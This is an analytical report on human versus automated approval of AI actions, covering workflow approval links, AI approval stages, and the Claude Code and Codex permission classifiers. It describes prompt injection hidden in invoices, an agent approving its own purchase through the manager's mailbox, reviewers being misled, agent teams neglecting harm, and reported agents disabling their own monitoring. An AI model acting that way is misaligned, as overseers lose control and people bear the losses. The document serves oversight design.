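Email security software opens links in incoming messages to look for malicious pages, and these can include approval links. Kwitny (2023), in *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links*, described a company whose workflows were suddenly being approved as soon as the email arrived. The "approve" link came before the "reject" link, and when Kwitny swapped them, the workflows were rejected just as quickly. Records of the internet addresses behind the clicks then pointed to Microsoft's email scanner.

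Atlassian, which makes software for handling staff and customer requests, has recorded the same fault in its own product. Its *Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks* says the problem arises when approvers can answer without signing in. Activepieces, another workflow company, found that putting both links in a Slack message also accidentally activated one of them.

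A single-use link does not protect against email scanners, because a scanner may use it first. With n8n's link buttons, the first decision stands, and later clicks open a page with a notice that no action is required. A manager who opened the email after a scanner had triggered the approval would be too late to decide.

Atlassian's workaround requires approvers to sign in. The company also proposes a confirmation page, a second button or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs). n8n's link buttons already open a confirmation page, and its general-purpose pause has an "Ignore Bots" option for link previewers and web crawlers. Kwitny instead exempted the approval emails from phishing checks, but acknowledged that an outsider could forge the exempt sender's address.

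These remedies work against a program that automatically opens every link. They are much weaker against an AI agent that can operate a browser, because the agent can read the confirmation page and press the second button. Requiring a login may not stop the agent either if the approver has left the browser signed in.

### Stages in which a model decides

Some companies want a model to answer approval steps. Microsoft's agent flows, a tool for automating office work, let a builder combine manual stages, AI stages and fixed conditions in an approval process. The builder finds this feature under the heading "Human in the loop". Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes an AI stage that receives written instructions and material such as a receipt, and returns "approve" or "reject" with a rationale.

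Microsoft's main example is an expense claim:

1. A model screens the claim. If it rejects the claim, the process ends.
2. A fixed condition checks the amount. A claim of $5,000 or less ends as approved.
3. A manager reviews a larger claim and can reject it.
4. A second model checks the claim against the budget and company policy, and can also reject it.
5. Finance staff make the final decision.

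People therefore review only large claims that a model has already approved. They see the claims that the first model rejects only if an employee complains, and automation bias may lead the manager to trust the claims it approves.

Microsoft says the routing options keep humans "always in control", but that depends on how the builder uses them. It recommends that sensitive processes, including financial transactions, include a human approval stage, but its expense example does not follow this advice for smaller claims. Microsoft also promotes AI approvals for travel and time-off requests, where a mistake usually does less harm.

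Another risk is that a claim without a decision continues to the next stage by default. Microsoft describes a model instructed to approve expenses under $500 and reject those over $300, which returns "Analysis failed" for a $400 claim. In the expense example, that claim would apparently go on to the amount check and end as approved, although neither a model nor a person had approved it. A builder who wants a person to handle undecided cases has to route them to one.

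Under the permissive reading of Article 14, this arrangement could still count as oversight if people set the instructions and the $5,000 limit, then revised them after studying the results. They could study the AI stage's input, decision and rationale, which Microsoft stores. Human approvers can see the decision and rationale in their approval history. If a claim ends without a human stage, no approver has that history, so someone would presumably have to look for the claim in the separate log of model runs.

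### An invoice approved by a purchasing agent

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent orders equipment, and the supplier sends an invoice for $4,200. A workflow emails the purchasing manager an approval link and pays the invoice once it receives approval. The manager has given the agent access to the mailbox so that it can correspond with suppliers. The agent finds the approval request, opens the link and approves the invoice for its own order.

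The manager could have clicked the link instead, or a script could have approved the invoice because it was under $5,000 and matched an order. The logs would differ as follows:

| Caller | n8n link buttons | n8n buttons in Slack | Microsoft agent flow with a stage for each caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Decision and time | Decision, time and the manager's identity | Manual stage assigned to the manager |
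| Fixed rule | Decision and time | The manager's identity, if the script uses the manager's account | Condition on the amount |
| Model | Decision and time | The manager's identity, if the agent uses the manager's account | AI stage with input, decision and rationale |

With link buttons, the three entries are indistinguishable. The Slack log is more detailed but could be more misleading, because it might name a manager who never saw the invoice. The time of the reply is a clue, as it was in Kwitny's case, but a program can wait before replying and a person can click within seconds. Like Uber in Amsterdam, a company with only these records would struggle to show what its reviewer had contributed.

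The difference between the callers matters if the invoice is a duplicate. The manager might remember paying it last month. The script would approve it unless its author had included a check for duplicates. A model might detect the earlier payment if it had access to the accounts. But the supplier could also hide text in the invoice telling the model to approve it, an attack known as prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats this attack as a way to bypass authorisation, in which the agent follows untrusted content using the authority of the person it works for.

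Requiring approval for the agent's own actions could help. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for AI tool calls* recommends approval for irreversible actions such as purchases, and coding tools make similar permission requests. But if a request goes to a mailbox or account the agent controls, the agent can answer it.

### Evidence for an auditor

The simplest improvement is to give the purchasing agent, the script and every other caller its own account, and to prevent them from using the manager's. *Authorization Architectures* cautions that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent was allowed to make it, so the log also needs to show who gave the agent its authority and for what task. The review says people should be able to trace each consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. It found few documented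 deployments that reliably achieve all three.

Even with separate accounts, a manager can lend theirs to an agent, so an important approval also needs proof that a person was present. A login at the start of the day is weak proof, because an agent may act later in the same session. The company could instead require the manager to touch a security key or use a fingerprint reader for each approval. That would show that someone was present, but not that they had read the invoice.

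Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* recommends combining the evidence, the proposed action, the person who decided, the deadline and what the software actually did in one record. For the invoice, that record would include the exact document the person saw and any recommendation from a model. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission website, asks whether an organisation could still reconstruct such details six months later. Royce Priem replied that some of them, such as whether the person could still intervene, are lost unless the system captures them at the time.

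Another contributor, Remy Wehrung, expected companies to use AI agents to collect this evidence, because people could not collect it for every decision. Mototsugu Shiraki answered that software can verify that a review took place but cannot supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them.

Finally, receiving the message should not be enough to give someone the authority to approve. A link that works without signing in lets anyone who has it approve the purchase. Even with accounts, the workflow should refuse an approval from the agent that proposed the purchase, or from any agent working for it. *Authorization Architectures* describes a well-designed system as one that can narrow authority each time one party passes it to another, but never widen it. A manager could then let the agent order equipment up to a certain price without letting it approve the invoices.

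LangChain's advice for companies that keep approvals in a separate system would support this. Under that advice, the reply that resumes the workflow should be only a signal to look up the decision in that system, and a changed request should need a new approval. The purchasing agent could still resume the workflow, but its "yes" would not release the money.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

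Even a complete log does not show that the callers checked the right thing. In Microsoft's expense example, two models examine a large claim at different stages, and each might leave a problem for the other to catch. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less in line with their intended values. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

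In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but the agents could not meet both goals. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Claude models.

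Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents running the same model. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

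Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group fail to help. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference fell to 4 points. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the calculation does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. For the news recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

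The researchers also tried a step much like a workflow approval, in which a coding agent could not finish its part until a reviewer agent approved it. They tested dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the project manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, and neither did requiring coders to refer concerns to the project manager.

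The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and able to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by 32 points. The specification alone helped less. It did not lead to more testing, and its benefit probably came from making the agents more cautious. The combination also helped in the news task, though with one model the team still scored 8 points below the single agent.

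The study included only Claude models, and its main tasks were writing software, not approving payments. It still gives a company reason to doubt that adding another AI stage will make an approval process much safer. For the invoice, the closest equivalent to a safety lead would be one reviewer who sees the order, the invoice and the payment history together and can stop the payment at any stage. The safety lead in the experiments was an agent, so the experiments show how a team of agents can check its own work better, not how people can oversee the team.

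## Coding agents: a second model answers the permission request

A company that builds a workflow can choose whether a model answers an approval step. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought the same choice to coding agents, which had until then asked the user before running a command that might do damage. In March, Anthropic introduced an auto mode for Claude Code in which a second model reviews such commands, and in August it made this mode the default for many users. OpenAI added a similar option, Auto-review, to its agent Codex in April. Anthropic compared its reviewing model with people and found that the model caught far more of the dangerous commands. The result probably holds for people who answer one prompt after another, but it is much weaker evidence about human oversight in general.

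### How Codex went from 720 requests to three

Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. To do anything outside those limits, it has to ask for approval. Users who disliked the interruptions could switch to Full Access mode, which removes the limits along with the requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature of the same name that keeps the limits but sends the requests to a separate Codex agent instead of the user.

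*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex acted inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved the action | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

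In manual mode, the user would have had to answer 720 requests. With Auto-review, only three reached the user. These figures measure the user's workload, not the reviewer's accuracy, since some of the 713 approved actions may have been dangerous and some of the seven refusals may have been false alarms. The reviewer also does not check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, so their safety depends on how strictly someone has set its limits.

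The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible comments, the relevant commands and their results, and the exact action that needs approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It weighs the harm the action could do against how clearly the user asked for it, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. If it refuses, Codex receives the reason and must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex abandons the current turn (its work on the user's latest message).

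A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer considers the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let the user authorize that kind of action. Companies can write part of the policy, so the reviewer sometimes enforces an employer's rules against the user.

OpenAI (2026) describes other controls around the reviewer in its own use of Codex. Administrators require the sandbox, block certain websites and set fixed rules for particular commands, and users cannot override these requirements. Codex also logs requests, approval decisions and results. When a security alert involves Codex, another AI agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. People therefore still review some of what Codex does, but mostly afterwards, and software selects what they see.

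### How Claude Code decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes that an action can take:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code, such as one that approves every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers normally keep the project under version control, which lets them inspect the changes later.
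3. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a second Claude model.

The classifier begins with a fast filter that answers yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows an action, the action runs. If the filter blocks it, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. This saves time because most actions need only the filter. The slower check corrects many false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had blocked.

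Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. Without the explanations, the agent cannot persuade the classifier that the user agreed to something. Anthropic removes the results because they can contain hostile instructions from a web page or a file. In its tests, adding the explanations and results also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. However, the classifier may then lack facts it needs. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", for example, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found the right job number. OpenAI does show its reviewer the results.

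The classifier is instructed to judge what a command would do as well as its wording. Anthropic's default rules cover irreversible deletion and searching for usable credentials, so the classifier, unlike the `rm -rf` script, would at least have had grounds to block the PocketOS deletion.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Users cannot change these thresholds, according to Anthropic's current documentation. They can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for another attempt. If the classifier returns no decision, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas it usually lets the action proceed if a hook crashes.

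Handing decisions back to the user works only if a user is there. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when refusals reached the threshold. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and continues, so repeated refusals may go unnoticed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, except where users had already chosen another default. In current versions, it is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Users can switch back to manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to force a prompt for chosen commands, such as those that publish code. The classifier cannot answer these prompts, so a company can still require human approval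 for those commands.

### Evidence of approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97 per cent. As with Uber's reviewers, a high approval rate alone does not show that people had stopped reading. Better evidence comes from users who arranged not to be asked. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to approve shell commands, and many of those rules allowed almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that began with "python".

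*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved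 without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect how many incidents they hear of. The sample was not representative, and the developers were describing their own habits.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people who always click "allow" may do so because of fatigue or pressure to deliver. Their approval therefore doesn't show that they would be happy for software to decide.

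### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

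The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone refused six, which by subtraction leaves 137 that both stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
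| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an action had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The catch rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but the person would have had to answer every prompt.

People also refused a smaller share of the planted commands that the classifier allowed (5.2 per cent) than of those it blocked (14.6 per cent). If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. Some commands were presumably harder for both to recognise. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, the classifier was tested on less variety than 1,053 cases would suggest.

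Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but even fresh testers approved five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main reason they did poorly overall. They may not have understood the commands, or may have seen little reason to protect an environment that was not theirs.

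### Error rates in the companies' own tests

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the complete classifier.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Complete classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

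At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the classifier wrongly refuses about 40 in 10,000 actions, compared with 850 for the filter alone. The agent usually needs only one more attempt after a wrong refusal, so Anthropic can tolerate some of them. But reducing false alarms also made the classifier miss more of the dangerous actions.

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from the most realistic test, but that test had only 52 dangerous actions, of which the filter missed about nine. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample is small because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody had to notice and record it. It was not random because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. Anthropic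 also used this test set when tuning the filter and comparing designs, which may make the miss rate look lower than it would be on new cases.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

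Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of dangerous actions that went further than the user wanted, 99.3 per cent of those involving prompt injection and 96.1 per cent of those in a set of difficult cases. The tests were largely synthetic because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own use. They differ too much from Anthropic's tests to show which product is safer. The reviewer also approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9 per cent may not all be false alarms, because some users may have approved requests they should have refused.

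Anthropic later paid Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic improved the classifier in response. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks, measured partly on cases that Anthropic had never had access to, fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were designed to find weaknesses and that 7 per cent is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

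Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against a model from OpenAI under Auto-review. But with the permission checks off, attacks on Claude still succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier works. Attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time in Full Access mode, which suggests that Auto-review and the sandbox together stopped many of them. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

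Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

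These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety software flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share of severe cases among them would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm. Users also chose their mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's claim that auto mode prevents harm, but cannot establish that claim.

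### An independent test with unstated limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Its 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, come from a benchmark that *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced to test Claude Code's auto mode. Each task had a hidden list of what the agent was allowed to change, and the requests often left those limits vague. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewing model approved.

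Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions its agent proposed, Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's reviewer approved 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state the limits, and gave the reviewers the same actions again.

| Product | Miss rate, limits unstated | Miss rate, limits stated | False alarm rate, limits unstated | False alarm rate, limits stated |
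|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The miss rates without stated limits differ a little from the original run because the models do not always give the same answer to the same request. In three rounds with the same 24 actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

A larger reviewing model did not reliably help. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5, the number of missed dangerous actions fell from ten to one, but only because the new model declined all 197 requests for a full check and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. The same blocking raised wrong refusals from 23 to 134 in a set of 224 permitted actions.

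The test is hard for the reviewers because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules they had never received. Those rules appeared in neither the request nor the agent's earlier results, but the user would often have known them. Most people know which files are theirs, and a permission prompt that named the files' owner would have let them use that knowledge.

Clear instructions helped even more than better review. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks and stated the limits from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stating limits in advance is what Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement.

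### "Safer than human oversight"

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The evidence does not show that software is safer than human oversight.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all the studies that favour auto mode over manual approval, and it sells the product. That does not make the figures wrong, and Anthropic published some unflattering ones, including the 17 per cent. But it chose what to compare. In the main study, people answered prompts about work that was not theirs. They had no data to lose, and they lacked the project knowledge that would have exposed many of the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' test.

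The narrower claim holds up fairly well against these objections. For commands that are clearly dangerous, the classifier is very probably better than the usual stream of prompts. Wu and colleagues found that developers working on their own projects also admit to approving actions without a close look. Even if people had caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still have caught only about 41 per cent, less than half the classifier's rate.

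How well people supervise an agent depends heavily on the task and the prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, compared with the testers' 13.6 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an unwanted lounge pass is easier to recognise than a destructive command, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

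Yan also tested having software pick out cases for a person to decide. A model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. People then approved 46 per cent of the overreach referred to them. Another group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them, and they blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach. Participants in all the groups felt they had a high degree of control.

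These results also suggest a risk in letting users reverse refusals. In Anthropic's study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. They saw no warning that the classifier had refused, and one would probably have made them more careful. But a user who routinely overturned refusals could undo much of the protection. OpenAI's design reduces this risk by limiting the user's approval to one retry and sending the action back to the reviewer.

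The comparison also leaves out most of the overseer's role under Article 14. A person who never reads a permission prompt may still notice that an agent has misunderstood the job and interrupt it. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Plans and single commands

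People appear to pay more attention to an agent's plan than to its individual steps. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

Many plan rejections are probably ordinary revisions, since one of the answers Claude Code offers is "No, keep planning", after which the user can say what to change. Dangerous commands are also rare, so the difference does not mean that people detect danger 13 times as often in a plan. Still, someone who asks for a revision has compared the plan with what they wanted, which the reviewing models struggled to do when the limits were unstated.

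*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that plans and diffs (displays of the changes to a file) give the reader the most information. Most approval prompts in products show a single raw command, which gives the least. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems and some other sensitive actions without close review.

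In the same survey, about two-thirds of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for stepping in, cited by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

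Claude Code already lets a user approve a plan and then leave the steps to auto mode. This division of labour is sensible because the person judges the purpose and the software checks commands without getting tired. However, an agent may depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. A user who has approved a plan therefore still needs to check the result, and the plan should state limits such as whose files the agent may delete.

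### Reviewers with less to review

Auto mode changes what people do as well as who answers the prompts. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports for Anthropic that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, usually runs three or four sessions at once and looks in when needed. He had started building a hook to approve the routine 90 per cent of actions and send sensitive ones to a person through Slack, but dropped it when auto mode arrived. Auto mode therefore took over the sensitive decisions that the hook would have sent to a person, as well as the routine approvals.

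Mitchell and colleagues argue that such changes weaken the people who remain responsible, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bauer, they say people lose the ability to intervene as automation improves, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and agents learn to write plans that are easy to accept and hard to judge. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use, so it supports a warning about coding agents more than a claim about a measured effect.

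In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63 per cent found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did, so many would struggle to discover a wrong approval later.

Both companies tell users not to rely on the reviewer alone. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It considered the 17 per cent miss rate a large improvement for people who had switched all prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for those who approved each action carefully. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In tests,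 they found cases in which the reviewer could be misled, and they do not claim that it protects against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

Some customers follow similar advice. The Nuro engineer returns to manual approval when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action on live infrastructure by hand, and told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That responsibility also covers the rest of the work, which includes many actions that no person has seen.

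The agent must also be unable to alter the reviewer, because otherwise the review is not oversight. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI found two agents weakening their monitoring during routine tasks. Claude Code's classifier does not accept custom rules from settings files inside the project folder, and its default rules forbid the agent to change its own permissions. Companies can protect their most important rules more firmly by keeping them in settings that only administrators control.

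Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to keep human reviewers capable. An agent could present its changes together after finishing a logical unit of work, and ask for separate approval only before consequential steps. Companies could rotate reviewers, make them practise the work without AI, and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from a quick approval. They could also plant known errors, as AESIA suggests. This test would be close to Anthropic's experiment, but the reviewers would be employees who know the project and have something to lose. It could also compare how well they review plans, diffs and single commands.
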